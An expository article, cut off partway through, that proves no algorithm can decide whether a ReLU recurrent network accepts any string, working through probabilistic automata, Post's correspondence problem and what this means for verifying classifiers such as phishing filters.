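# Why no algorithm can decide whether a recurrent neural network accepts any string, and what this means for verification

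## What does it mean to ask whether a recurrent network accepts any string?

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and, after each item, updates a vector of numbers called its hidden state. To classify a string, such as a text, the network reads it to the end, computes one number from the final hidden state, and accepts the string if that number passes a fixed threshold. The strings it accepts form its language. The emptiness problem is to decide whether a given network's language is empty, meaning that the network accepts no string. No algorithm does this correctly for every network, even if all the networks are of a very simple kind. This limits verification, which means proving or disproving that a network has a stated property on all the relevant inputs.

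For a phishing filter, asking whether the network accepts any string means asking whether there is any text it would flag. Chiper and Ionescu (2025), in *Every Character Counts*, trained a recurrent network that processes an email character by character and labels it as phishing or clean. The network has an alphabet of 95 symbols and a hidden state of 64 numbers, and it is small enough to run in a browser extension. Suppose someone has the weights of such a filter and wants to answer the question by running it on a test set. A single flagged email shows that the answer is yes. If the filter flags none, we learn very little, because the text it would flag may be gibberish that nobody would think to put in a test set.

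For a filter in use, the more worrying question is whether some text of a certain kind gets the opposite label and is let through. Chiper and Ionescu looked for such texts by changing up to a tenth of the characters in phishing emails, and all the models they tested were vulnerable. A search like this can find a bad input, but if it finds none, one may still exist. Only an argument that covers every possible text would rule that out.

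### The network and its language

The theorem concerns a simpler design than the phishing filter, which has several extra components. This simpler design goes back to the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman. A common approach at the time gave each position in a sequence its own block of input units. Elman (1990) objected in *Finding Structure in Time* that this rigidly limits the length of a sequence, because the input layer must have room for the longest one. He instead fed the values of the hidden units back into the network at the next step, along with the next input. This gives the network a memory, and its design sets no limit on the length of the input.

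Letters have to enter the network as numbers. One-hot encoding gives each letter of an alphabet its own position in a vector, with a 1 there and a 0 everywhere else. Elman coded a vocabulary of 29 words this way, giving each word its own bit in a 31-bit vector. For an alphabet with two letters, U and D, the codes are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

Take an alphabet of m letters and a network with n hidden units. Its description consists of a starting state h(0), a matrix A with n rows and n + m columns, a vector b of n numbers, and, for the output, a row c of n numbers and a single number d. All of these are rational, so that a finite text can specify the network completely. When the letter with code x(t) arrives, the network computes

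h(t) = ReLU(A[h(t−1); x(t)] + b),

where the square bracket stacks the old state on top of the letter's code, and ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by 0. After the last letter, at step ℓ, and only then, an output unit computes

y = σ(c·h(ℓ) + d),

where σ is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). It maps every number into the interval between 0 and 1, and it maps 0 to 1/2. Elman's own networks differ from this in one respect that matters later: their activation function kept hidden values between 0 and 1, whereas a ReLU unit has no upper limit.

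There are three ways to compare the output y with the threshold, 1/2. Under the test ≥, the language of the network is the set of all non-empty strings for which y ≥ 1/2. The tests > and = define two other languages in the same way. These three languages can differ even for a network with one hidden unit. In one example, the state h starts at 0, U adds 1 to it, D subtracts 1, ReLU stops it from falling below 0, and the output is σ(h − 2).

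| String | Hidden state after each letter | Output | Accepted under |
|---|---|---|---|
| UUD | 1, 2, 1 | 0.27 | no test |
| DUU | 0, 1, 2 | 0.50 | ≥ and = |
| UUU | 1, 2, 3 | 0.73 | ≥ and > |

UUD and DUU contain the same letters and get different verdicts, because the ReLU absorbs a D that comes first.

All three languages of this network are plainly non-empty, but they become empty if U instead replaces h by h/2 + 1/2, D replaces it by h/2, and the output is σ(h − 1). The proof takes one line. If h is below 1, then so are h/2 + 1/2 and h/2, so the state never reaches 1 and the output never reaches 1/2. No amount of testing could show this. A run of U's takes the state to 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, and after ten of them the output is about 0.4998, so a tester might well expect a longer string to cross the threshold. Ideally, a general method would find either such a proof or an accepted string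 for any network.

### Decidable, semi-decidable, undecidable

A yes/no problem is decidable if some algorithm gives the right answer on every input after finitely many steps. The number of steps doesn't matter, so an algorithm that takes longer than the age of the universe still counts. The problem is undecidable if no such algorithm exists.

The standard example is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given computer program will eventually stop on a given input. Hamkins and Nenu (2024) set out the usual proof in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* If some procedure decided the problem, we could write a program q that takes the text of another program p as input and calls the procedure to find out whether p would halt on its own text. If p would halt, q goes into an endless loop; otherwise, q halts at once. When q runs on its own text, it therefore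 halts exactly if it does not halt, which is a contradiction, so the procedure cannot exist.

Hamkins and Nenu point out that Alan Turing's 1936 paper contains neither the halting problem nor the self-referential proof that it is undecidable, though textbooks tend to credit the paper with both. Turing's machines run forever by design, and his paper deals with related problems, such as whether a program ever prints a given symbol. Stephen Kleene gave the self-referential proof in 1952, and Martin Davis used the name "halting problem" in a 1958 book. Hamkins and Nenu still think it is reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, partly because the printing problem and the halting problem translate easily into each other.

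Running a program until it stops confirms that it halts, but if the program never halts, the run never ends. A problem is semi-decidable if it has an algorithm like this, which confirms every "yes" answer but may run forever when the answer is "no". The logician Emil Post observed in 1944 that a problem is decidable if both its "yes" and its "no" answers can be confirmed this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* proves this by running the two procedures together. One of them must finish, and that one gives the answer. Since the halting problem is undecidable, no procedure can confirm, for every program that runs forever, that it does.

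Once one problem is known to be undecidable, reductions can show that others are too. A reduction from problem P to problem Q is an algorithm that turns each instance of P into an instance of Q with the same answer. An algorithm for Q could then be used to decide P, so if P is undecidable, Q is too. For example, the argument with q shows that no algorithm can decide whether a program halts on its own text. This problem reduces to the general halting problem, which allows any input, by turning each program p into the pair (p, p), where the second p is the input. It is easy to get the direction backwards, but the reduction must go from the problem already known to be undecidable to the new one.

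### The theorem

With these terms in place, the result is short to state.

Suppose we are given a finite alphabet and a recurrent network over that alphabet with ReLU hidden units and one sigmoid output. No algorithm can decide, for every such network, whether some non-empty string produces an output of at least 1/2. The problem is also undecidable if the output must be strictly greater than 1/2, or exactly 1/2.

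Deciding whether a network accepts at least one string is called the non-emptiness problem. Deciding whether it accepts none is the emptiness problem. Swapping the "yes" and "no" answers of an algorithm for either problem would give an algorithm for the other, so the two are equally hard to decide and the theorem covers both.

Non-emptiness is easier to semi-decide than emptiness, and the difference matters in practice for verification. A procedure can confirm that a network accepts something by trying all strings of length one, then all of length two, and so on until the network accepts one. Each check is exact. The sigmoid is increasing and equals 1/2 at 0, so comparing y with 1/2 is equivalent to comparing c·h(ℓ) + d with 0, and a computer can calculate that rational number without rounding. Non-emptiness is therefore semi-decidable. Emptiness is not, because by Post's observation both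 problems would then be decidable. If the accepted strings represent failures, this search will find a failure whenever there is one, but no procedure can certify every network that has none.

No algorithm can compute, from a network's weights, a maximum length for the shortest string the network accepts, if it accepts any. If one could, trying every string up to that length would decide whether the network accepts anything, which no algorithm can do. So for any computable formula proposed as such a bound, some network accepts only strings longer than the formula gives, and accepts at least one.

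The theorem rules out a single algorithm that answers correctly for every recurrent network. For any individual network, the question still has a correct answer, and some trivial program prints it. The halving network above, for example, has an empty language, and the proof took one line. A tool that handles most of the networks people build is also compatible with the theorem.

The model uses a sigmoid only in the output layer. Comparing the sigmoid's output with 1/2 is equivalent to comparing its input with 0, so one could remove the sigmoid and use 0 as the threshold without changing any of the three languages. The problem is therefore hard because of the ReLU units. The theorem does not settle the question for networks with sigmoids in the hidden layer.

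The arithmetic has to be exact as well. In the halving network, the hidden state after k U's needs k binary digits, so this single number holds more information as the string grows. Real hardware rounds the state. With standard 32-bit floating-point numbers, the stored state reaches exactly 1 by the twenty-fifth U, and the network then accepts a string that its exact version rejects. Finite precision, in which every number has a fixed number of bits, therefore changes which strings networks accept. It also changes what is decidable about them.

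Finally, strings may be of any length. Chiper and Ionescu cut every email at 1,500 characters, which leaves finitely many texts to check. Brute force could therefore decide whether their filter, as it runs in a browser, ever flags anything, but it would take far too long because the number of texts of that length over 95 symbols has 2,967 digits. The theorem applies to the idealised network, which has no length cap and no rounding. People who hope for a guarantee that does not depend on where the input ends also have an idealised network in mind.

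Undecidability can also arise without a search through strings. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) proves a similar question undecidable for ReLU networks that receive no letters, where the unknown is the starting state. For networks that do read letters, the undecidability proof combines two reductions. The first turns any probabilistic automaton, a finite-state machine that moves at random between states as it reads letters, into a recurrent network that accepts exactly the strings to which the automaton gives a high enough probability (or, for the test =, exactly the required probability). The second turns Post's correspondence problem, the undecidable problem of whether some sequence of word pairs spells the same text on both sides, into a probabilistic automaton that accepts at least one string if and only if the problem has a solution.

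## How can a recurrent network imitate a probabilistic automaton?

A probabilistic automaton moves between states at random, whereas a recurrent network always reaches the same hidden state on the same string. The network can still imitate the automaton by using its hidden state to store the probability that the automaton is in each of its states. The current probabilities and the next letter are enough to calculate the new probabilities exactly, so the network can update them as it reads. This update is difficult to implement because the automaton has a separate table of probabilities for each letter, while the network has one weight matrix for all letters.

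### Rabin's automaton

In an ordinary finite automaton, the current state and the next letter determine the next state. In Rabin's (1963) *Probabilistic Automata*, they determine a probability for each possible next state. One practical reason for this change was that circuits meant to be deterministic behave randomly when their components malfunction.

Suppose the automaton has k states. Each letter a of the alphabet has a k × k matrix P(a), whose entry in row j and column i is the probability that the automaton moves to state j if it reads a in state i. The entries in column i sum to 1 because they cover every possible move from state i. A matrix of non-negative numbers whose columns each sum to 1 is called column-stochastic. The start vector s is a column vector with a 1 for the start state and a 0 for every other state. The row vector f has a 1 for each final state and a 0 for every other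 state. All the probabilities are rational.

Let the vector p list the probabilities of the states at some moment. To find the probability of state j after the letter a, we multiply the probability of each old state by the probability of moving from there to j, and add up the products. This is what row j of the matrix product P(a)·p computes, so reading a replaces p by P(a)·p. The acceptance probability of a string is the probability that the automaton is in a final state at the end. For the string abc, it is

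f·P(c)·P(b)·P(a)·s.

The first letter's matrix is furthest to the right because it acts on the start vector first. Rabin and Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*, both write the outgoing probabilities in rows instead of columns, so their products run from left to right, but the probabilities are the same. Columns are convenient here because a network also puts its weight matrix to the left of the state.

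To get a language from these probabilities, we compare each string's probability with a threshold θ between 0 and 1. Rabin called θ a cut-point and accepted a string if its probability was strictly greater than θ. The tests ≥ and = define two more languages, as they do for networks. We again leave out the empty string.

In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) gives a small example of an automaton with two states, q₁ and q₂, and two letters, α and β. It starts in q₁, which is also its only final state.

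| Next state | From q₁ on α | From q₂ on α | From q₁ on β | From q₂ on β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₁ | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| q₂ | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0 |

The first two columns of numbers form P(α), and the last two form P(β). On α, the automaton moves to q₁ with probability 1/3 and to q₂ with probability 2/3, whichever state it was in. On β, it switches to the other state. Every string ending in α therefore has acceptance probability 1/3. Adding a β raises this to 2/3, a second β brings it back to 1/3, and so on. A string with no α has acceptance probability 1 if it has an even number of β's and 0 if it has an odd number.

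When acceptance requires a probability of at least 1/2, the automaton accepts strings that consist of an even number of β's and strings in which an odd number of β's follows the last α. An ordinary finite automaton could also recognise this language, because only four acceptance probabilities occur.

Rabin proved that probabilistic automata can recognize languages that ordinary finite automata cannot. He used a two-state automaton whose acceptance probabilities come arbitrarily close to every number between 0 and 1. For any two thresholds, some string has a probability between them, so the two thresholds give different languages. There are uncountably many thresholds but only countably many ordinary finite automata, so most of these languages have no ordinary automaton.

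### One weight matrix for several letters

A probabilistic automaton uses a separate matrix for each letter, but a recurrent network multiplies its old hidden state by the same matrix whatever the letter is. The letter changes only what the network adds to the result.

A network cannot imitate even the two-state example by storing each state's probability directly in its own hidden unit. After β, the new probability of q₁ is the old probability of q₂. The unit for q₁ must therefore turn the hidden state (1/3, 2/3), which the network reaches after α, into 2/3, and (0, 1), which it reaches after β, into 1. Both results are positive, so ReLU has not altered them, and the sums that went into ReLU differ by 1/3. If the next letter is α instead, both sums change by the same amount, so they still differ by 1/3. But after α the probability of q₁ must be 1/3 in both cases, so no choice of weights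 works for both letters.

Bollig's explanation is that an automaton with k states and m letters has m·k² transition probabilities, whereas the network's weight matrix holds only k·(k + m) numbers. For large automata, the matrix is indeed too small. In the example, though, both counts are 8, and the attempt fails only because the two letters have to share their weights.

Some other kinds of network avoid the problem. A second-order network multiplies hidden values by input values, so each letter can in effect select its own matrix. A first-order network, such as Elman's, can only add them. *First-Order Versus Second-Order Single-Layer Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Goudreau, Giles and colleagues, compares the two designs for units that output only 0 or 1, and finds that a first-order network with extra output layers can implement any ordinary finite automaton, but only if some states are split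 into equivalent copies. *Symbolic Feedforward Networks for Probabilistic Finite Automata* (2025) instead applies a separate stochastic matrix for each letter of the string. For the networks in the undecidability theorem, the solution is to split states.

### Copying the states

The construction replaces the automaton with one whose state also records the last letter read. Each state q gets one copy (q, a) for each letter a, meaning that the old automaton would be in q and the last letter was a. If the old automaton moves from q to r with probability p when it reads a, the new one moves from every copy of q to (r, a) with probability p. All copies of a final state are final.

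No letter comes before the start state to determine which of its copies to use. Any copy works, because the copies of a state differ in how the automaton enters them but have identical outgoing transitions.

The new automaton accepts every non-empty string with the same probability as the old one. After reading a string that ends in a, the new automaton is in one of the copies labelled a, and its probability of being in (q, a) equals the old automaton's probability of being in q. This follows by induction on the length of the string, because a state's label never affects the next transition.

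Copying the states keeps the letters' matrices from overlapping. Only the letter a leads into a copy labelled a, so the row for that copy contains only zeros in every other letter's matrix. We can then add all the matrices together without losing any probabilities, because each row of the sum comes from exactly one letter's matrix.

For the two-state automaton, there are four copies, ordered (q₁, α), (q₂, α), (q₁, β), (q₂, β). The first two rows of the summed matrix come from P(α) and the last two from P(β). Each column now sums to 2, because it contains one complete set of probabilities for each letter. The remaining task is to make only the rows for the current letter contribute.

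### The four-unit network

Bollig's network has one hidden unit for each copied state. Its weights are as follows:

- The starting hidden state h(0) is the start vector of the copied automaton.
- The weights between hidden units are the sum of the letters' matrices.
- The input weight from a letter to a unit is 1 if the unit's copy has that letter as its label, and 0 otherwise.
- Every hidden unit has bias −1.
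- The output weights are 1 for final states and 0 for others, and the output bias is −θ.

For the example, this table contains every weight in the hidden layer, along with the output weights:

| Unit | From unit 1 | From unit 2 | From unit 3 | From unit 4 | From α | From β | Bias | To output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: (q₁, α) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 2: (q₂, α) | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
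| 3: (q₁, β) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 4: (q₂, β) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The input weights and the bias together work as a gate. If the letter is α, units 1 and 2 receive 1 from the letter and −1 from the bias. These cancel, leaving the sum of the old probabilities weighted by the transition probabilities, as in the automaton. Units 3 and 4 receive nothing from the letter, so the bias lowers their totals by 1. This makes the totals zero or negative, and ReLU sets them to 0.

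Take the string αβ, with the threshold 1/2. The network starts in the state (1, 0, 0, 0).

| Letter | Weighted sums of old state | Letter plus bias | Total | New state after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | (1/3, 2/3, 0, 1) | (0, 0, −1, −1) | (1/3, 2/3, −1, 0) | (1/3, 2/3, 0, 0) |
| β | (1/3, 2/3, 2/3, 1/3) | (−1, −1, 0, 0) | (−2/3, −1/3, 2/3, 1/3) | (0, 0, 2/3, 1/3) |

The final states are the copies of q₁, which are units 1 and 3. Their values add up to 0 + 2/3 = 2/3, the probability that the automaton accepts αβ. The output unit subtracts the threshold and applies the sigmoid, which gives σ(2/3 − 1/2) = σ(1/6) ≈ 0.54. This is above 1/2, so the network accepts αβ. After α alone, the output is σ(1/3 − 1/2) ≈ 0.46, so the network rejects α.

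With θ = 1/2, the output matches the acceptance probability only in how it compares with 1/2. The output always lies between about 0.38 and 0.62, even for strings that the automaton accepts with probability 0 or 1. Multiplying all the output weights and the output bias by 100 would push the output for αβ very close to 1 without changing which strings the network accepts.

### Why the imitation is exact

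In general, an algorithm can turn any probabilistic automaton and any rational threshold θ from 0 to 1 into a recurrent network with ReLU hidden units and one sigmoid output. For every non-empty string, the network's output is above, at or below 1/2 exactly when the automaton's acceptance probability is above, at or below θ, respectively.

Induction on the length of the string shows that, after any number of letters, the hidden state equals the copied automaton's vector of probabilities, so the hidden values are never negative and always sum to 1. The sum is an invariant, meaning that it is 1 at the start and every step preserves it.

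At the start, the hidden state is the start vector, which contains a single 1, so the claim holds. Now suppose it holds for the hidden state h, and let a be the next letter. There are two cases for a hidden unit.

If the unit's label is a, the letter's 1 cancels the bias. The unit's row in the summed matrix is the same as its row in P(a), because the other letters' matrices have only zeros in that row. The unit therefore computes the corresponding entry of P(a)·h, which ReLU leaves unchanged because it is not negative.

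If the unit has another label, the letter contributes nothing, and the unit subtracts 1 from a weighted sum of the hidden values before applying ReLU. The weights are probabilities, so none is greater than 1, and the hidden values sum to 1. The weighted sum is therefore at most 1, so the result is zero or less and ReLU returns 0. The entry of P(a)·h for this unit is also 0, because the letter a never leads to a copy with another label.

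In both cases, the new value is the corresponding entry of P(a)·h, so the new hidden state is P(a)·h. Its entries are non-negative. They also sum to 1, because each column of P(a) sums to 1 and multiplying by P(a) therefore preserves the total. This completes the induction.

Let p be the probability that the automaton accepts the whole string. The output weights add up the values of the final states, which gives p, and the bias subtracts θ. The output is therefore σ(p − θ), so comparing it with 1/2 is the same as comparing p with θ.

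The proof depends on the invariant that the hidden state is always a probability distribution. Bollig states the key step for every hidden state whose entries lie between 0 and 1, without requiring that they sum to 1, and in this form the step is false. For example, if the four-unit network has the hidden state h = (1, 1, 1, 1) and reads the letter β, unit 2 should become 0 because its label is α. But its weighted sum is 4 · 2/3 = 8/3, and subtracting 1 leaves 5/3, which ReLU does not change. The theorem still holds because the network starts with a probability distribution and each letter turns one distribution into another, so it never reaches this hidden state.

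Stronger gates would also make the step true as Bollig states it. If the network has n hidden units, we can replace the input weights of 1 by n and the biases of −1 by −n. A weighted sum of n numbers between 0 and 1, with weights of at most 1, cannot exceed n, so every unit with the wrong label would then be shut off. In the example, 3 would be large enough. The original gates leave no margin for rounding error. In the first step of the run above, unit 4 had a total of exactly 1 − 1 = 0, so if a rounding error had made the first hidden value slightly larger than 1, unit 4's value would have been positive.

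The proof assumes nothing about the start vector except that its entries are non-negative and sum to 1. The construction therefore also covers automata that choose their start state at random, which Rote's definition allows. The network begins with the start-state probabilities as its hidden state.

An automaton with k states and m letters becomes a network with k·m hidden units, and computing the weights takes little more than copying numbers. The construction therefore reduces the non-emptiness problem for probabilistic automata, which Rote proves undecidable in several ways, to the same problem for networks. The theorem can fix the network's threshold at 1/2 because the output bias can shift whatever threshold the automaton uses to that value.

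Probabilistic automata cannot necessarily imitate every recurrent network. Other constructions let recurrent networks do much more, up to simulating Turing machines.

### From Minsky's units to probabilities

Bollig traces the technique to Marvin Minsky's 1954 doctoral thesis. Minsky later proved that for any finite-state machine, there is a neural network that simulates it. *Minsky's neural automata* (2002) describes this network as having one unit for each combination of a state and an input letter, the same number as in the construction above.

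*Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata* (Svete and Cotterell, 2023) adapts Minsky's construction to language models, which assign probabilities to strings. The network's hidden units output 1 if their input is positive and 0 otherwise. At any time exactly one unit is on, and it represents the automaton's current state together with the letter that led there. A bias of −1 makes each unit act as a logical "and". The unit turns on only if it gets a 1 from the previous state and another from the current letter, since 1 + 1 − 1 is positive but 1 + 0 − 1 is not. The network looks up the probabilities of the next letter in its output layer.

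This version covers only deterministic automata, in which the current state and the next letter leave one possible next state. The network can't track several possible states at once, because its n on-off units have at most 2ⁿ combinations. Svete and Cotterell give an example of an automaton that the network can't imitate. It chooses between two branches at the start, and each later letter b is nine times as likely on one branch as on the other, so the odds between the branches grow ninefold with every b. To predict the next letter correctly, a network would have to track odds that take infinitely many values.

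Bollig's construction moves the probabilities from the output layer into the weights between the hidden units, so that several units can be partly on at once. It therefore needs ReLU. In the network for αβ, a step function would turn both 1/3 and 2/3 into 1, and the probabilities would be lost after the first letter. Svete and Cotterell note that ReLU could replace the step function in their own network, because the function's only inputs there are −1, 0 and 1, and both functions give the same outputs for these.

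For language models, Svete, Nowak and colleagues (2024) closed the gap left by the earlier paper in *Lower Bounds on the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Language Models*. They proved that a ReLU network can track the state probabilities of any probabilistic automaton that generates strings, including non-deterministic ones. Such an automaton generates the letters itself, so in each state the probabilities of all letters and of stopping sum to 1. In Rabin's automaton the letter is given, so the probabilities of the next states sum to 1 for each letter separately. The network's size is again proportional to the number of states times the number of letters.

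To keep all the possibilities open, the network may need more precise hidden values as the string gets longer. Svete and colleagues showed that the number of bits it needs for these values grows at most in proportion to the length of the string. The same bound holds for Rabin's automata. If D is a common denominator of all the transition probabilities, each letter multiplies the hidden values by fractions with denominator D. After t letters, every hidden value is a multiple of 1/Dᵗ, and writing it down takes at most about t·log₂(D) bits each for the numerator and the denominator. The two-state example needs far fewer bits, since its hidden values are always 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The automata that encode Post's correspondence problem need more bits as the string grows, because they store the text spelled out so far in the binary digits of a probability.

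## Why can no algorithm tell whether a probabilistic automaton accepts any string?

Recurrent networks can imitate probabilistic automata, so it is enough to show that the question is undecidable for automata. The proof reduces Post's correspondence problem, a puzzle about lists of words, to this question. Bollig gives a short version for the tests = and ≥, and Rote's survey of the known proofs gives the extra step required for >.

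### Post's correspondence problem

An instance of the problem is a finite list of pairs of words. We choose a sequence of one or more pairs, with repeats allowed, and join their first words in order to make one text and their second words in order to make another. The problem is to decide whether some sequence makes the two texts identical.

For the two pairs α = (10, 101) and β = (11, 1), the sequence αβ is a solution because the first words spell 10·11 = 1011 and the second words spell 101·1 = 1011. The sequence βα is not, because the first words spell 1110 and the second words spell 1101.

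All solutions of this instance are repetitions of αβ. After α, the second text is ahead by a single 1. Another α would give 1010 and 101101, which differ in the fourth letter, so the next pair has to be β, which makes the texts equal again. A sequence that starts with β can never make the texts equal. As long as it contains only β's, the first text is twice as long as the second, and the first α puts a 0 in the second text where the first text has a 1.

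This instance is easy to settle by hand. The general problem is semi-decidable, because we can try all sequences in order of length, but Emil Post proved in 1946 that it is undecidable. Turlough Neary showed in 2015 that it is undecidable even with only five pairs. Rote found a mistake in Neary's proof and fixed it by lengthening the words of one pair.

The undecidability comes from the halting problem for Turing machines, which are simple computers that move along a tape and read and write one cell at a time. For any machine and input, we can write down a list of pairs of words whose solutions spell out the machine's run until it halts. During the run, the second text is always one step ahead of the first. The first text can only catch up by repeating the latest contents of the tape, but the pairs that do this also add the next contents to the second text.

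Suppose a machine starts in state q on the first cell of a tape that contains ab. It replaces the a with b, moves right and enters state r. There it reads the b in the second cell and halts. If we write the state in front of the cell being read and separate the steps with slashes, the run is qab/brb/bH, where H marks the halt.

| Pairs added | Text from the first words | Text from the second words |
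|---|---|---|
| (/, /qab/) | / | /qab/ |
| (qa, br), (b, b), (/, /) | /qab/ | /qab/brb/ |
| (b, b), (rb, H), (/, /) | /qab/brb/ | /qab/brb/bH/ |
| (bH, H), (/, /) | /qab/brb/bH/ | /qab/brb/bH/H/ |
| (H//, /) | /qab/brb/bH/H// | /qab/brb/bH/H// |

The pairs (qa, br) and (rb, H) encode the machine's two rules, and pairs such as (b, b) copy the symbols that do not change. Once H appears, pairs such as (bH, H) erase the tape one cell at a time, and (H//, /) completes the first text so that it matches the second. If a machine never halts, H never appears and the second text stays longer than the first. A solution therefore exists if and only if the machine halts.

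This works only if every solution begins with the starting pair (/, /qab/), since otherwise (b, b) alone would be a solution. The usual way to ensure this is to insert extra marks between the letters so that only the starting pair has two words with the same first symbol. Rote's list also includes a pair that adds blank cells at both ends, so that the machine never runs out of tape. Any alphabet can be coded in 0's and 1's, so the problem is undecidable even for binary words.

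One text can become longer than the other by any number of letters. An ordinary finite automaton reading the sequence of pairs has only finitely many states, so it cannot always store the extra letters. A probability can have any number of binary digits, so it can encode a whole text.

### An automaton that turns a text into a fraction

The main building block is a probabilistic automaton with two states, a start state and a final state, that reads 0's and 1's.

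| Letter | In the start state | In the final state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | stays | moves to the start state with probability 1/2, otherwise stays |
| 1 | moves to the final state with probability 1/2, otherwise stays | stays |

Let p be the probability that the automaton is in its final state. Initially, p is 0. Reading a 0 replaces p by p/2, and reading a 1 replaces it by p/2 + 1/2. The halving network does the same arithmetic, with U in place of 1 and D in place of 0.

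In binary notation, halving a number moves all its digits one place to the right, and adding 1/2 puts a 1 in the first place after the point. Each new letter therefore becomes the first digit, ahead of the earlier letters. On the text 1011, p takes the values 0.1, 0.01, 0.101 and 0.1101, which are 1/2, 1/4, 5/8 and 13/16. By induction, the acceptance probability of any text is the binary fraction whose digits after the point are the text in reverse.

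Rabin already described this automaton in 1963 and, as Rote notes, credited it to E. F. Moore.

### One automaton for each side of the pairs

We need automata that read names of pairs, such as α and β, instead of 0's and 1's. The first automaton treats each name as the first word of its pair, and the second automaton treats it as the second word. For example, when the first automaton reads α, it does in one step what the binary automaton does when it reads 1 and then 0. Its matrix for α is therefore the product P(0)·P(1). The columns of such a product still sum to 1, so the result is still a probabilistic automaton.

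In general, a word with ℓ letters and backward fraction r replaces p with r + p/2^ℓ. The two pairs in the example therefore give the following rules.

| Letter | Automaton | Word | Backward fraction | New value of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | first | 10 | 0.01 = 1/4 | 1/4 + p/4 |
| α | second | 101 | 0.101 = 5/8 | 5/8 + p/8 |
| β | first | 11 | 0.11 = 3/4 | 3/4 + p/4 |
| β | second | 1 | 0.1 = 1/2 | 1/2 + p/2 |

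On the string αβ, the first automaton's probability goes from 0 to 1/4 after α, then to 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16 after β. The second automaton's probability goes from 0 to 5/8, then to 1/2 + 5/16 = 13/16. The two probabilities differ after α but are equal after αβ. In binary, 13/16 is 0.1101, and the digits after the point are the common text 1011 read backwards.

Let A₁ and A₂ be the probabilities that the first and second automata accept a given string. If the string solves Post's problem, both automata process the same text, so A₁ = A₂. The reduction also requires the converse, that A₁ = A₂ only if the two texts are the same.

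### Why every word must start with 1

The converse can fail because zeros at the end of a fraction do not change its value. The automaton reverses the text, so zeros at its beginning end up at the end of the fraction. For example, the texts 1 and 01 give the binary fractions 0.1 and 0.10, which both equal 1/2.

This would produce false solutions. If the list contains only the pair (01, 1), Post's problem has no solution, because the first text is always twice as long as the second. But after reading this pair's name once, both automata accept with probability 1/2.

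If every word starts with 1, every text does too, and its fraction ends in 1. A number has at most one finite binary expansion that ends in 1, so different texts give different numbers, and A₁ = A₂ holds exactly for solutions.

To bring any list of non-empty words into this form, Bollig replaces each 0 by 10 and each 1 by 11. Every word then starts with 1. The second digit of each two-digit block is the original letter, so the new list has the same solutions as the original. The pair (01, 1) becomes (1011, 11), and the two automata now give 13/16 and 3/4. The words in α and β already start with 1, so they need no recoding.

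Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda, who first proved the theorem in 1969, avoided the difficulty by writing the fractions in base 3 and using only the digits 1 and 2.

### Testing whether the two probabilities are equal

The emptiness problem compares the acceptance probability of one automaton with a fixed threshold, so we have to combine the two automata into one. The combined automaton tosses a fair coin before it reads anything. On heads it runs the first automaton and accepts if that ends in its final state. On tails it runs the second and accepts if that does not end in its final state. Its acceptance probability is

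A = ½(A₁ + 1 − A₂) = 1/2 + ½(A₁ − A₂).

This equals 1/2 exactly when A₁ = A₂. For αβ it is ½(13/16 + 3/16) = 1/2, and for α it is ½(1/4 + 3/8) = 5/16. The combined automaton has four states. Its start vector implements the coin toss by assigning probability 1/2 to each of the two original start states.

This proves the theorem for the test =, so no algorithm can decide, for every probabilistic automaton, whether it accepts some non-empty string with probability exactly 1/2. The empty string must be excluded because A₁ and A₂ are both 0 before the first letter, which always gives A = 1/2, but an empty sequence of pairs doesn't count as a solution. Rote points out that Hugo Gimbert and Youssouf Oualhadj, whose 2010 paper introduced this two-step version of the proof, forgot to exclude the empty string.

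The test ≥ needs another step because strings that are not solutions can lie on either side of 1/2. The string β, for instance, has A = ½(3/4 + 1/2) = 5/8. We need an acceptance probability that is largest when A = 1/2 and falls off in both directions. The product A(1 − A) has this property, since

A(1 − A) = 1/4 − (A − 1/2)².

To obtain an automaton with this acceptance probability, we run two copies of the combined automaton on the same string and accept if the first copy accepts and the second rejects. The copies make their random moves independently, so the probabilities of these two outcomes multiply. Each state of the new automaton is a pair of states of the combined automaton, which gives 4 · 4 = 16 states. The probability of moving from one pair to another is the product of the two individual probabilities.

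| String | A₁ | A₂ | A | A(1 − A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | 1/4 | 5/8 | 5/16 | 55/256 ≈ 0.215 |
| β | 3/4 | 1/2 | 5/8 | 15/64 ≈ 0.234 |
| βα | 7/16 | 11/16 | 3/8 | 15/64 ≈ 0.234 |
| αβ | 13/16 | 13/16 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Some non-empty string therefore reaches a probability of at least 1/4 if and only if Post's problem has a solution. Since no algorithm can decide whether Post's problem has a solution, none can decide whether a probabilistic automaton accepts any non-empty string when the acceptance test is ≥.

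Nasu and Honda's equality test mixes three automata at once, using the identity

½A₁A₂ + ¼(1 − A₁²) + ¼(1 − A₂²) = 1/2 − ¼(A₁ − A₂)².

Here the maximum is 1/2 instead of 1/4, and again only solutions reach it. The mixture needs 12 states instead of the product's 16, but Rote finds the two-step method conceptually simpler.

Rote states that the problem is undecidable for every fixed threshold strictly between 0 and 1, not only for 1/4 and 1/2. Mixing in a fixed chance of acceptance can move the threshold. For example, if an automaton accepts outright with probability 1/3 and otherwise runs the product automaton, an acceptance probability of 1/4 becomes 1/3 + (2/3)(1/4) = 1/2. Similar mixtures can produce other thresholds.

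### From "at least" to "more than"

The product automaton doesn't work for the strict test >. A(1 − A) never exceeds 1/4, so no string passes the test > 1/4, whether or not Post's problem has a solution. We have to raise the acceptance probabilities of the solutions slightly above the threshold without raising any other string's probability above it.

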